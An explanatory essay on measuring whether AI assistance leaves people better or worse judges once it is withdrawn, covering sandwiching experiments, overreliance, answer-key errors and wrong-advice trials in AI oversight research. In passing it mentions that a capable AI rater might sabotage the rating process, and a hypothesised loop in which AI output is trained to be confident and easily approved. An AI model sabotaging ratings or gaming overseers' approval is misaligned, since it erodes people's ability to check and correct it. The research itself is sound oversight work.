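# Measuring whether AI assistance leaves people better judges after it is withdrawn

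## What does it mean for AI help to leave someone a better judge?

AI-assisted judgment means using an AI system to help decide questions such as whether the evidence supports a health claim, a program does what it should, a scan shows disease, or another AI's answer is true. Researchers mostly study it by measuring how well people judge while they have the assistant. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, sorts the work on fact-checking into studies of how accurate the tool is, whether a correction changes people's belief in the claim it corrects, and whether a person and the tool together do better than either alone. None of these studies measures how well a person judges new claims later, without the assistant.

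Suppose Nadia and Colin each have to judge the claim that adults who rarely exercise perform better after drinking a sports drink. The only evidence is a trial in trained athletes, and their AI assistant correctly says it is insufficient. Both answer "insufficient" and get the same mark, but Nadia read the description of the trial and saw that it included no one who rarely exercises, while Colin relied on the assistant's verdict.

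Next month Nadia and Colin will each judge, alone, the claim that a reading app helps adults who are learning a second language. The only trial was in children. Trattner's *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) proposes an account of how checking evidence turns into lasting skill. On that account, Nadia should do better because she has practised asking whether the people in the study are the people in the claim, which works here too, whereas Colin has practised agreeing. Most people would probably expect the same, but it isn't certain. Colin may have read an explanation after copying the verdict and learned the rule from it, and Nadia may have forgotten the rule by next month. Their marks from the first session were identical, so they don't show who will do better.

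### The basic terms

Judging here means deciding whether a claim, an answer or a piece of work is right, and "the evidence doesn't settle it" counts as a decision. To score judgments, researchers need an answer key, a set of reference judgments, usually from experts, that they treat as correct. Machine-learning papers call this ground truth or golden labels. Mistakes in the key carry over into every accuracy figure based on it.

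Assisted accuracy is the share of judgments a person gets right while the assistant is available. Unaided accuracy is the share the person gets right without that assistant or any equivalent AI. Equivalent AI is excluded because a person who loses one chatbot but can still use a similar one is still assisted.

In a withdrawal test, people who have worked with an AI assistant do the task without it. The meaning of the result depends on which other resources they can use. Judging a claim with a search engine takes a different ability from judging it from memory alone, and Trattner asks researchers to state which of these they tested.

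In the psychology of learning, Pan and Bjork (2020) define retention as keeping knowledge and skills over weeks, months and years, and transfer as applying them beyond situations that match the training. In judging, transfer means using what someone learned from practised items to judge new ones. If a test repeated the sports-drink claim, Colin could pass by remembering the answer.

Assisted and unaided accuracy can differ, as in this example with made-up numbers. Three groups start out equally good at judging claims, practise with an assistant, and a month later judge new claims of the same difficulty without it.

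| Group | Unaided, before practice | Assisted, during practice | Unaided, a month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| B | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| C | 60% | 80% | 50% |

A study that ended with the practice session would report the same 20-point gain for all three groups. Group A became better at judging. Group B did better only while it had the assistant. Group C ended up worse, but researchers would need a comparison group to tell whether the assistant caused the decline, since people also forget things without using AI.

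Something like Group C does occur. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, gave high-school students a plain GPT-4 chatbot for maths practice. Their practice grades went up, and once the chatbot was gone they did worse than students who had never had it. (That comparison is with other students, so it does not show that anyone fell below their own starting point.)

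### Where the distinction comes from

Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, review decades of psychological research that distinguishes learning from performance during practice. They define performance as what an observer can measure during or just after practice, and learning as relatively permanent changes that support retention and transfer. Either can change without the other, and some ways of practising improve one while making the other worse.

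The clearest case they describe is a 1979 experiment by J. B. Shea and Morgan. People learned three arm movements, each of which involved knocking over three small wooden barriers in a set order. One group practised each movement 18 times in a row, while the other did the same number of trials with the movements in an unpredictable order. The first group was faster during practice. But ten minutes later, and again ten days later, the mixed-order group did better overall, including on a new movement that neither group had practised. Rohrer and Taylor found the same reversal in 2007 with people learning to calculate the volumes of four kinds of solid. People who practised one shape at a time got more answers right during practice, but fewer a week later, than people who practised the shapes in mixed order.

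The review also reports that learners tend to take smooth practice as a sign that they are learning. So asking users whether an assistant has made them better judges is a poor substitute for testing them.

Those experiments varied the order of practice, and nobody in them had a machine that supplied the answer. They show that a good practice score is weak evidence of learning, but not that AI help does damage or that making a task harder always teaches more.

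*Partners in Cognition* (Salomon, Perkins and Globerson, 1991) draws a similar distinction for computer tools, between effects *with* a technology, which occur while people use it, and effects *of* it, which appear when they work without it. For example, a metronome can help a pianist keep time while it ticks, which is an effect with the metronome, and can also leave her keeping better time after she switches it off, which is an effect of it.

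The other old source, Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), is about what happens to people whose job is to watch a machine. In the industrial process plants she described, engineers automated whatever they could and left the operator to monitor the rest and take over when something went wrong. Her argument has two distinct parts.

Bainbridge argued that physical skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring "may now be an inexperienced one". Knowledge deteriorates too, because people retrieve it efficiently only if they use it often, and they build it only by acting and seeing the results. Yet operators usually have to take over when the process is already behaving oddly, which calls for more skill than average. The operators of her day had once run the plants by hand and still relied on that experience, which later operators would not have.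 The same worry applies to any study of AI assistants whose participants learned the job before the assistant existed. They may perform well without it for reasons that won't apply to their successors.

The other part of the argument holds even if operators keep their skills. The company installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, yet the operator is supposed to check its work, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". If the computer weighs more factors, faster, than a person can, the operator cannot follow its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable overall. And if human judgment was not good enough to make the decisions, it is hard to see what standard the operator should use to check them.

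For the first problem, she recommended some hands-on control in every shift or, failing that, time on a simulator. Practice helps much less with the second. Her article is a short argument with scattered supporting studies, so it gives no estimate of how quickly or how much skill fades. A review about thirty years later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found that the ironies remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable.

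### Why it matters for overseeing AI

Developers use human judgments to train many AI models and to evaluate finished ones. In the best-known training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind of answer they preferred. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), mostly at Google DeepMind, point out in *Human-AI Complementarity* that once answers become too hard for people to evaluate, training can reward whatever looks good. One response is to give the raters an AI assistant.

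Jain and colleagues tried this on fact-checking. Their raters judged sentences written by Google's Gemini models, and the answer key came from high-quality human ratings. On the full set of 1,918 sentences, the AI checker alone matched the key 87.7% of the time, and unaided individuals matched it 75.1% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, unaided people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%, which is a reason to keep people involved.

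A rater who depends on the assistant is no use when the assistant is wrong. When Jain and colleagues showed raters the assistant's reasoning and verdicts, the raters did worse than unaided raters on the sentences the assistant had got wrong. This is overreliance, which means accepting an assistant's answer when it is wrong. Showing raters only search results and quoted evidence produced no detectable harm of this kind. A rater who always agrees with the assistant adds no information to its rating. If that rating is then used for training, the assistant's mistakes enter the training data labelled as human judgment.

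Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend Bainbridge's argument to people who supervise AI agents (systems that carry out many steps on their own). They claim that "oversight degrades the overseer" and describe a possible loop. A tired or deskilled supervisor approves things quickly. If developers count approvals as success, training favours confident, easily skimmed output, which supervisors then scrutinise even less. This is a position paper, and the loop is a hypothesis they have not measured, but each step is plausible enough to be worth testing.

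Having AI do all the rating would not solve the problem. Jain and colleagues note that developers still use human judgments to train and evaluate the AI raters, and that a capable enough AI rater might itself try to sabotage the process. People therefore still need to be able to tell whether the ratings are sound.

### The calculator objection

There is a good case for not worrying about whether AI help leaves people better judges. Trattner, who designed a protocol for measuring retained skill, concedes that "a calculator can be valuable without teaching arithmetic". A specialist's tool can be worth having even if the specialist could never match it alone. Maintaining a skill takes time and effort, which tools are partly meant to save.

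The evidence from withdrawal tests of actual calculators is also encouraging. Ellington (2000), in *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes*, combined 53 studies. When students who had used calculators in class took tests without them, their arithmetic was no worse, and in some groups better, and their problem-solving improved. Ellington found too little data to draw conclusions about retention and none that allowed an analysis of transfer. Teaching may also matter. The Education Endowment Foundation's *What maths teachers need to know about pupils using calculators* reports that calculators help provided that pupils learn mental methods alongside them.

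In *When calculators lie*, LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019) rigged an on-screen calculator to add 15% to the answers on two problems. One problem asked the age in 1994 of a grandmother born in 1942, and the calculator displayed 60. Of the 94 students who used the calculator on that problem, 20 either re-entered the sum or overrode the answer. On the second problem, a division, 8 of 109 did. Students who scored higher on a numeracy test were more likely to notice the errors. In a later experiment, an incentive for good performance improved students' overall accuracy but didn't make them more suspicious of the calculator.

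The study shows that students who knew something about the subject were more likely to catch a tool's errors, and that motivation alone may not make up for a lack of knowledge. It can't show that calculators made these students inattentive, because it had no comparable group who had grown up without them.

Judging a tool's output can take much less knowledge than producing it. The Education Endowment Foundation gives the example of 4271.3 × 289.6. Nobody should work that out in their head, but a pupil who knows that it is roughly 4,000 × 300, or 1,200,000, will see that a calculator display of about 123,000 must be wrong. An overseer of AI may likewise need only the equivalent of the rough estimate, though for many judgments nobody knows yet what that would be.

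So the objection applies in many cases. If the assistant will always be available and someone else has made sure it is reliable, it makes little difference whether the user could manage without it. Retained skill matters when people will have to judge alone, or when their job is to judge the tool. Judging the tool is the daily work of people who rate AI output, though it is rarely part of using a calculator.

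### What a study has to measure

Finding out whether an assistant has left people better judges requires three separate measurements: how good the assisted judgments are, whether the person or the assistant did the judging, and how well the person judges once the assistant is withdrawn.

The quality of assisted judgment can be measured by comparing the verdicts with the answer key. "Sandwiching" experiments do this by having non-experts work with a model and experts check the result. Nadia and Colin both score full marks on this measure.

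To find out who did the judging, the researchers need a way to tell a checked answer from a copied one. They might have the assistant deliberately give a wrong verdict and see who follows it, or ask a question that the verdict doesn't answer. Trattner suggests asking which change to the sports-drink trial would change the right response. Nadia can say that running the trial in people who don't exercise would change it, but Colin has to go back and read.

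Measuring what remains after the AI is withdrawn requires testing people without it on new claims, after a delay, against a stated comparison. Trattner's two formal measures, the Epistemic Transfer Effect and the Tool-Removal Cost, separate the later effect of having practised with AI from the immediate effect of having the tool. Good results on the other two measurements don't guarantee a good result on this one. Nadia, for example, did her own judging and got it right, but she could still fail on the reading app next month.

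## Can a non-expert with an AI assistant judge as well as an expert?

Assisted judgments are fairly easy to assess as long as experts can mark them. But much of the interest in the question comes from people preparing for AI systems that know more than any expert, and nobody will be able to mark judgments made with those systems' help. Sandwiching is a way to practise for that situation while experts can still catch the mistakes.

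Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed a way to study how people can get a model's best advice on a subject they know less about than it does, and how they can tell that they have got it. Her example was GPT-3, a language model trained on a vast amount of text about illness. It could probably have given better health advice than strangers on Reddit, but by default it continued the prompt as a random internet user might. Cotra suggested choosing a task at which the model is sandwiched between two groups of people, better than one and worse than the other. Researchers would then look for a method that lets the weaker group reproduce the stronger group's judgments. For instance, people who know English and have only a French dictionary might try to train a translation model as well as bilingual people could.

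### The three roles and the two loops

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) turned the proposal into an experimental procedure with three roles. The non-experts understand the task and make an honest effort, but lack some knowledge or skill needed to do it or to supervise a model doing it. The model contains most of that knowledge, but its answers don't reliably reflect it. The experts also have the knowledge, but take no part until the end.

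In the inner loop, the non-experts try to get the model to do the task well. They can question it, prompt it in different ways or retrain it, but they may not consult the experts or read what the experts have written. In the health example, that rules out doctors and the medical literature. The non-experts might decide to accept only advice that the model supports with reasonable-sounding evidence and gives consistently however they phrase the question. They stop when they are convinced that the model does the task well. The experts examine the model's work only after that, comparing it with what the model does under their own careful supervision.

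In the outer loop, researchers use the experts' verdict to improve the method, then run the inner loop again. Eventually they decide whether any method of that type is good enough, how often it fails and how harmful the failures would be. They ultimately want a method that works the first time, because once AI systems surpass the experts there will be no outer loop to correct it.

### The first test

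Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version. Participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced live experts. One task used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection drawn largely from practice tests for school, university and professional exams. The other used questions from QuALITY about short stories of around 5,000 words. Reading one properly takes 15 to 30 minutes, but participants had five, so they needed the model to find the relevant parts.

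| | Exam questions (MMLU) | Timed reading (QuALITY) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The assisted non-experts scored about 15 points below the experts on one task and 17 below on the other, but they did much better than they had alone and about 10 points better than the model did with the best prompting. The expert figures are rough. The first is a guess at what a committee of specialists would score, and the second comes from people who read the stories without a time limit.

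The experiment was very small, with five people on each task. Bowman and colleagues left out the best performer on each, who had scored 84% and 89% without help. Sandwiching requires participants who are less capable than the model, but this exclusion also removed the people the assistant was least likely to help. Participants saw the correct answer after every question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. People supervising a model that knows more than anyone would not get that feedback.

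Access to the model also raised people's average confidence on the exam questions from 54% to 80%, while their accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. Bowman and colleagues pooled the four participants' answers, weighting each by confidence. Pooled answers to the exam questions with the maximum confidence of 99% were right 81% of the time.

### The baseline of simply deferring

Someone who adopts every answer the model gives will get the same score as the model without judging anything. An assisted person has added something only if they score higher than the model alone. Bowman's participants scored higher, but a person can do this without scrutinizing the model at all.

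As an example with made-up numbers, suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-option questions, and knows which ones those are. If she guesses at the rest, she scores 55%. The model scores 60% both on the questions she knows and on the ones she doesn't. If she answers what she knows and copies the model on everything else, she scores 40% plus 60% of the remaining 60%, which is 76%. She gets this score without evaluating any of the model's answers, and the result is very close to the pattern in Bowman's exam questions.

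Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed Bowman's data and found signs of this strategy. On the exam questions, participants were less likely to be right when their conversation with the model went beyond one turn, and the same pattern appeared in a replication. If cross-examining the model were what helped, one would expect participants to be right more often after longer conversations.

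The evidence isn't conclusive, because people probably talk longer about questions they find hard. The strategy also can't explain the gain on the reading task, where nobody knew the story beforehand and participants reported checking the model by asking for a quotation and looking it up in the text. But the explanation is plausible for the exam questions, and it matters for oversight because an advantage that comes from having knowledge the model lacks will shrink as models' knowledge grows.

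Bowman's result is also unusual in the wider literature. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. When the AI was better than the people, the two together usually did worse than the AI alone.

### Questions the non-experts could not answer

Recchia and colleagues removed the shortcut by using subjects their participants were unlikely to know: contract law, evidence law, surgery, and the grammar of an invented language called Lojban. Each of 192 people recruited online answered four two-option questions, one per subject. They answered alone, chatted with GPT-3.5, and then answered again. (The paper's introduction to the study mentions GPT-4, but the method section and the appendix both give GPT-3.5.) The researchers chose the questions so that the model, asked directly, was right on exactly three of each person's four. Participants knew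 that the model was usually but not always right.

People scored 55% alone, barely above chance, and 71% after talking to the model. Copying the model's direct answers would have given them 75%, and the difference was statistically significant.

Each person faced one question on which the model's direct answer was wrong, and the published counts show that people got 72 of these 192 cases right. If they had also accepted all 576 of the model's correct answers, they would have scored 84%. They scored 71%, so they must have missed about 100 of the questions the model had got right, more than the 72 errors they corrected.

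People also contributed little to some of those catches. In 20 of the 72 conversations, the model gave the right answer, although it had given the wrong one when the researchers tested it. In 40, people got contradictory statements from the model, pieced the answer together by asking about it in several ways, or both. The model's inconsistency probably also explains some of the lost correct answers. Catching contradictions worked on GPT-3.5, but it would fail against a model that was consistently wrong or good at deceiving.

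Before chatting with the model, half of the participants could read two arguments it had written, one for each option. This is a one-round version of debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. The arguments had no detectable effect on overall accuracy, which was 73% with them and 69% without. But participants who had them were more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong, and generally moved less towards its answer. This pattern is desirable in an oversight method, but it came from an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance, so the finding needs repeating.

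Seven minutes a question, with nothing to consult except the model being judged, may not be a fair test. Recchia and colleagues' second study addressed much of this problem. They hired 106 freelancers, who each worked through 48 questions over several weeks for $17.50 a question. For each question, the freelancers recorded a first estimate, read an answer written by GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes searching the web. They were not allowed to use AI chatbots, but half received AI-written suggestions about what to look up.

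People without the suggestions scored 74% and people with them scored 73%, so about 16 hours of research per person did no better than copying GPT-4. The suggestions may have been too weak to help, since experts thought only about 40% of them would be useful to a non-expert. Ten more people who did the research without seeing an AI answer also averaged 73%.

The research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong, and a $15 bonus for each correct answer didn't prevent this. Recchia and colleagues attribute the effect to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what you already believe. They suggest that people who found support for any claim in the answer took it as support for the conclusion.

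Scores varied less among the people who had seen GPT-4's answers but not the suggestions (a standard deviation of 4 points) than among the ten who had seen no answers (12 points). Two of the ten scored about 90% and 88%, better than all 106 of the others, and two scored 50% and 58%. Perhaps seeing an AI answer pulls everyone's scores towards the AI's own, helping weak researchers and holding back strong ones. But this comparison can't establish that, because only ten people saw no answers and they weren't assigned at random.

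GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are long out of date. A current model would probably do better on these questions, which would make deferring a harder baseline to beat and leave fewer errors for people to find.

### Checking court papers

Those experiments used quiz questions, but a more recent one used real paperwork. When a debt collector sues someone who doesn't respond, an American court can rule for the collector by default after checking that the documents meet the legal requirements. Staff at the Los Angeles Superior Court have about four minutes to check each case. For *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) built an assistant on GPT-4.1 that assesses whether each requirement is met and cites the passages it relied on.

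They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and assigned them at random to work with the assistant or without it. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case, and decided whether each of seven requirements was satisfied. The analysis covers 204 evaluations per branch. (Sixty-six students with 12 cases each would make 792 evaluations, nearly twice as many as the two branches contain, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

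Averaged over the seven requirements, students were right 88% of the time alone and 94% with the assistant, and they were about 26% faster with it. The assistant alone scored 93%, so students who used it did about one point better than if they had accepted all its answers, a difference that was not statistically significant. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted a few that unaided students had avoided.

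However, a student who ticked "satisfied" for every item without opening a file would also have scored about 94%, because only 89 of the 1,428 items in each branch were defective. Two of the requirements had no defects. With so few defects, overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether a reviewer can find them.

The assistant did help students check paperwork, mainly by stopping them from rejecting valid paperwork. Calculations from the paper's figures suggest that these false alarms fell from roughly 144 to 76, while the number of defects found rose from 67 to 75 out of 89. Most of the increase in defects found came from a single requirement.

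### Mistakes in the answer key

All of these scores depend on the answer key. In the court study, the key also came from law students. A lawyer trained them to apply detailed guidelines, three of them reviewed each case independently, and the majority decided the answer. That study's scores therefore measure agreement with careful, repeated work by similar people more than agreement with experts.

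Errors in an answer key make real differences in accuracy look smaller. Suppose that every question has two possible answers and that the key has random errors at a rate *e*. A person whose true accuracy is *a* gets a mark when they and the key are both right or both wrong.

measured accuracy = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e* = *e* + *a*(1 − 2*e*)

Subtracting one group's score from another's cancels the lone *e* and leaves the true gap multiplied by 1 − 2*e*. If the key is wrong 10% of the time, groups with true accuracies of 80% and 70% will score 74% and 66%, so a 10-point gap becomes 8 points. Even a perfect judge would be expected to score only 90%. The smaller gap is harder to distinguish from chance, so the study needs over 50% more questions to detect it.

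We can't observe *e* directly, but we can estimate it roughly from how often experts agree. If two experts each err independently at rate *e*, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, and the factor 1 − 2*e* equals the square root of (2 × agreement − 1). In the court study, pairs of annotators agreed at least 88% of the time on every requirement. Agreement of 88% would imply an error rate of about 6% per annotator, which a majority vote of three would reduce to about 1%. These estimates are probably too low. People who learned from the same lawyer may share the same misreadings, and when most items are satisfactory, annotators will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only moderate for some requirements.

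Experts agree far less about the kind of question that overseers of advanced AI may face. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score research proposals that an AI model had written. When one researcher preferred one proposal to another, other researchers had the same preference 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Discussion alone didn't raise agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement reached 68% only for judgments that researchers made with strong confidence after discussion, which were fewer than a fifth of the total. For their final set of 92 pairs, Baig and colleagues also required a clear gap between the two scores, and estimated agreement at 77%. A more conventional calculation, possible for 50 of the pairs, gives 83%.

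If the formula above applied here, a true 10-point gap would show up as about 7 points at 77% agreement and less than 3 at 53%. But the formula assumes there is a right answer that the experts sometimes miss. Baig and colleagues reviewed recordings of the discussions and found that someone had misread the proposal in 17% of the disagreements. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about things such as how well a technique would generalise. In another 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. More careful reading would fix the misreadings, but it wouldn't resolve disagreements about how to weigh those criteria.

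Keeping only the pairs that experts agree on gives a cleaner answer key but drops the contested questions, where overseers may need the most help. Experts can also agree on a wrong answer.

### When the experts use AI too

The calculation assumed that the key's errors are random. If the experts used an AI system to write the key, they probably aren't.

Suppose that Nadia and Colin, the careful checker and the copier from earlier, each judge 100 claims with an assistant that is wrong about 10 of them. Their answers are scored against those of experts who used the same assistant and adopted all 10 of its mistakes. Colin copies every verdict, so he scores 100 even though he is right about only 90 claims. Nadia catches every mistake and is right about all 100, but she scores 90. Random errors in the experts' answers would have narrowed Nadia's lead, whereas these errors put Colin ahead.

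The key can score Colin above Nadia even if the experts copy only some of the assistant's errors. If the assistant is wrong at rate *w*, and the key shares a fraction *s* of its errors and is otherwise correct, Colin scores 1 − *w*(1 − *s*) and Nadia scores 1 − *ws*. Colin comes out ahead whenever *s* is more than one half. Below that, the ranking is right, but the key still gives Colin too much credit. Giving the experts a different assistant helps only if it makes different mistakes.

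Experts are unlikely to have used AI to produce older answer keys. The MMLU questions, for example, date from 2020, before chatbots were in general use. For a key made today, researchers need either to have the experts work without AI and verify that they did, or to check a sample of the answers independently.

Some researchers openly replace the experts with AI. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, describe their experiment as a sandwich. It aims to help people who can't program specify a website. In the main tests, one AI model plays the non-expert and another marks the resulting document against a target that AI also wrote. With one model, asking the simulated user a series of simple, structured questions raised the share of requirements met to 55%, from 36% with ordinary conversation. Zhou and colleagues also compared their simulated user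 with real ones, and human judges of some of the finished websites favoured the method too. Simulated users make it easier to compare methods, but the main tests cannot measure how well people judge, with or without help, because no person plays the non-expert.

### The missing phase

Even with human participants and a perfect answer key, sandwiching as researchers usually run it measures only how accurate participants are with the assistant's help. The experiment ends once experts have marked the work, so participants aren't tested after the assistant is withdrawn. Planting wrong advice would help to show who was copying the assistant during the session, but not how well anyone could judge without it afterwards.

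Bowman's 2022 experiment came close, by accident, to measuring whether practice with an assistant leaves people better judges on their own. Participants answered all 100 of their assisted questions first, and then 100 different questions alone. The 57.2% score for people alone on the exam questions therefore came from people who had just had long practice with an assistant. But the score doesn't show how that practice affected them, because nobody had tested them beforehand and there was no comparison group that had practised without the model.

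Studies should add a withdrawal test, scored against a key that experts produced without AI. This would be a small extension to the court study. Worledge and colleagues already have one group that practised with the assistant and another that practised the same task without it. The researchers could bring both groups back a month later, give everyone 12 new cases and no assistant, and include enough defective files that ticking "satisfied" throughout would score badly. If the students who had used the assistant then found fewer defects than the others, using it would have kept them from gaining some of the skill that the others gained by working alone, even though they had looked better while they had the assistant.

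## Did the person judge, or copy the assistant?

Testing the law students again a month later would show how well they had learned to check court papers, but not whether they had judged the papers themselves or copied the assistant while they had it. Their scores with the assistant wouldn't show this either, because a student who accepted all its answers would have scored about 93%, and a student who read every page could easily have scored the same.

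### Why the score can't show it

An assisted person's accuracy is an average of two accuracies, one on the items where the assistant is right and one on the items where it is wrong. If the assistant is right on a share *p* of the items:

assisted accuracy = *p* × (accuracy when the assistant is right) + (1 − *p*) × (accuracy when the assistant is wrong)

If an assistant is right 85% of the time (a made-up figure), three people who work in completely different ways can get the same score.

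| | Accuracy when the assistant is right | Accuracy when the assistant is wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies every verdict | 100% | 0% | 85% |
| Checks, imperfectly | 92% | 45% | 85% |
| Ignores the assistant | 85% | 85% | 85% |

The imperfect checker corrects almost half of the assistant's mistakes, but she gains no accuracy overall because she also rejects 8% of its correct verdicts, which are far more common. To beat an assistant that is right with probability *p*, the share of its mistakes that she corrects has to be more than *p*/(1 − *p*) times the share of its correct verdicts that she rejects. That multiple is 5.7 for an assistant that is right 85% of the time, and 99 for one that is right 99% of the time.

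### When copying makes sense

Copying the assistant can be rational. With the 99% assistant, a person who wrongly rejected 1% of its correct verdicts would have to catch 99% of its mistakes to match its accuracy. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) accepts that if an AI's errors are random, so that nobody could spot them, a person who wants the best score should always follow the AI when it is more accurate on average. Colin, who copies the assistant's verdicts, may be using it sensibly.

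Approving every answer is fine if Colin only wants right answers, but it becomes a problem when somebody treats his approval as evidence about the assistant. Suppose the items are yes-or-no questions, and Colin approves an answer when his final answer matches it. Because he approves everything, an answer he has approved is 85% likely to be right, the same as before he looked at it.

The imperfect checker also scores 85%, but 90% of the answers she approves are right. She rejects about 14% of the assistant's answers, and half of those are wrong, compared with 15% of its answers overall. Approval from the person who ignored the assistant is even stronger evidence, since 97% of the answers he agrees with are right. A developer looking for the assistant's mistakes can learn from either of these people, but not from Colin.

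### Wrong-advice trials

The most direct way to tell whether people judged or copied is to look at items on which the researchers know the assistant's verdict is wrong. One option is to wait for it to make mistakes, as Jain and colleagues did with the sentences where their fact-checking assistant was least confident. Seeing its evidence, reasoning and verdicts misled raters when it was wrong, but when it was right they scored 86%, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. The two effects roughly cancelled out, leaving no significant overall gain, so overall accuracy alone would not have shown how strongly the assistant influenced raters in both directions.

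Raters who saw only search results and quoted evidence were right on 79.3% of the sentences the assistant had got right and 64.0% of those it had got wrong. Accuracy when the assistant is wrong means little without an unaided score to compare it with. Unaided raters got 61.5% on the sentences the assistant had got wrong, which was not significantly different, so the 64.0% doesn't show that raters were skilled at catching the assistant's errors.

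The unaided raters also did 10 points worse on the sentences the assistant got wrong. Questions that are hard for an AI are often hard for people too, so part of the gap between items with right and wrong advice may reflect the difficulty of the items rather than the effect of the advice. Researchers can avoid this by randomly choosing, for each person, which items the assistant answers incorrectly, so that each item comes with right advice for some people and wrong advice for others.

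Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments of this kind. They were looking for what they call cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. Participants answered seven questions that each had a tempting wrong answer. (In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.)

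In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a GPT-4o chatbot as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short rationale.

| | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

People gained about 25 points when the advice was right and lost about 14 when it was wrong (the paper's abstract gives 15). They opened the chat on a little over half of the questions. When they did, they followed right advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. People with access to the chatbot were also more confident in their answers (77% compared with 65%), even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

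The 79.8% figure overstates the influence of the wrong advice. People working alone missed more than half of these questions, and many of them presumably gave the same tempting answer as the chatbot. Comparison with the no-chatbot group gives a better estimate. People opened the chat on 52.8% of the wrong-advice questions. If an unopened chatbot made no difference, the whole 14-point loss came from those questions, where it averaged about 27 points. The chatbot would then have caused roughly a third of the wrong answers that people took from it. They may have copied the other two-thirds just as thoughtlessly, but the scores can't show this because people would have got those questions wrong anyway.

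A 30-second time limit in the second experiment barely changed how often people followed wrong advice. In the third, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each question whether they were right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for people without the payments and feedback. Shaw and Nave conclude that the combination reduces surrender but does not eliminate it.

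The paid group may have rejected more wrong advice because they were working out more of the answers themselves. Everyone also answered one question without the chatbot, and the payments and feedback raised accuracy on it from 42.4% to 64.2%. On the wrong-advice questions, the paid group scored 45.5% and the others 30.7%, which is about 19 points below the paid group's unaided score and about 12 points below the others'. One unaided question per person is a rough baseline, but these figures give no sign that people had become harder to mislead.

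### How many wrong-advice trials?

A few wrong-advice trials give only a very rough estimate of how often an individual follows wrong advice. If someone follows half of the wrong verdicts they see, the 95% margin of error is about ±31 percentage points with 10 trials, ±20 with 25, and ±10 with 100. A person who rejects all 10 wrong verdicts could still have a true rate of following them as high as 26%.

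Comparing groups is easier because researchers can pool people's answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between correcting 40% and 50% of wrong verdicts, a study needs about 385 wrong-advice judgments in each group. If the assistant is naturally wrong 15% of the time, the study needs about 2,600 judgments per group in total. A real study would need more, because these figures are calculated as if every judgment were independent, and one person's answers tend to resemble each other.

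Making the assistant wrong more often gives researchers more errors to study. Shaw and Nave made theirs wrong about half the time, and so did Schemmer and colleagues, whose AI was normally 86% accurate. But few people would keep using an assistant that bad, and its errors may change how people treat it. Trattner cites earlier research in which people who had experienced an automated aid's failures checked its advice more than people who had only heard about them. Experiments with very frequent errors may therefore underestimate how much people copy from an assistant that is nearly always right.

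### Recording a judgment before the advice

When someone gives a wrong answer on a wrong-advice trial, the answer doesn't show whether they would have made the same mistake alone. Many researchers therefore ask people for a judgment before showing them the advice, then let them revise their answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people follow AI advice when they should, and 20 of them used this procedure. The most common measure was still the accuracy of the final decision, which 16 studies reported.

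Schemmer and colleagues use the first judgment to define two ratios:

- **Relative AI reliance:** of the items where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share on which the person switched to the right answer.
- **Relative self-reliance:** of the items where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share on which the person kept the right answer.

Suppose that Colin and Nadia, who checks the evidence, make the same first judgments about 20 true-or-false claims and then see the assistant's verdicts.

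| First judgment | Assistant | Number of claims | Colin ends up right on | Nadia ends up right on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong | Right | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Right | Wrong | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **20** | **15** | **17** |

Colin's relative AI reliance is 100% (5 out of 5), and his relative self-reliance is 0% (0 out of 4). Nadia's are 80% and 75%.

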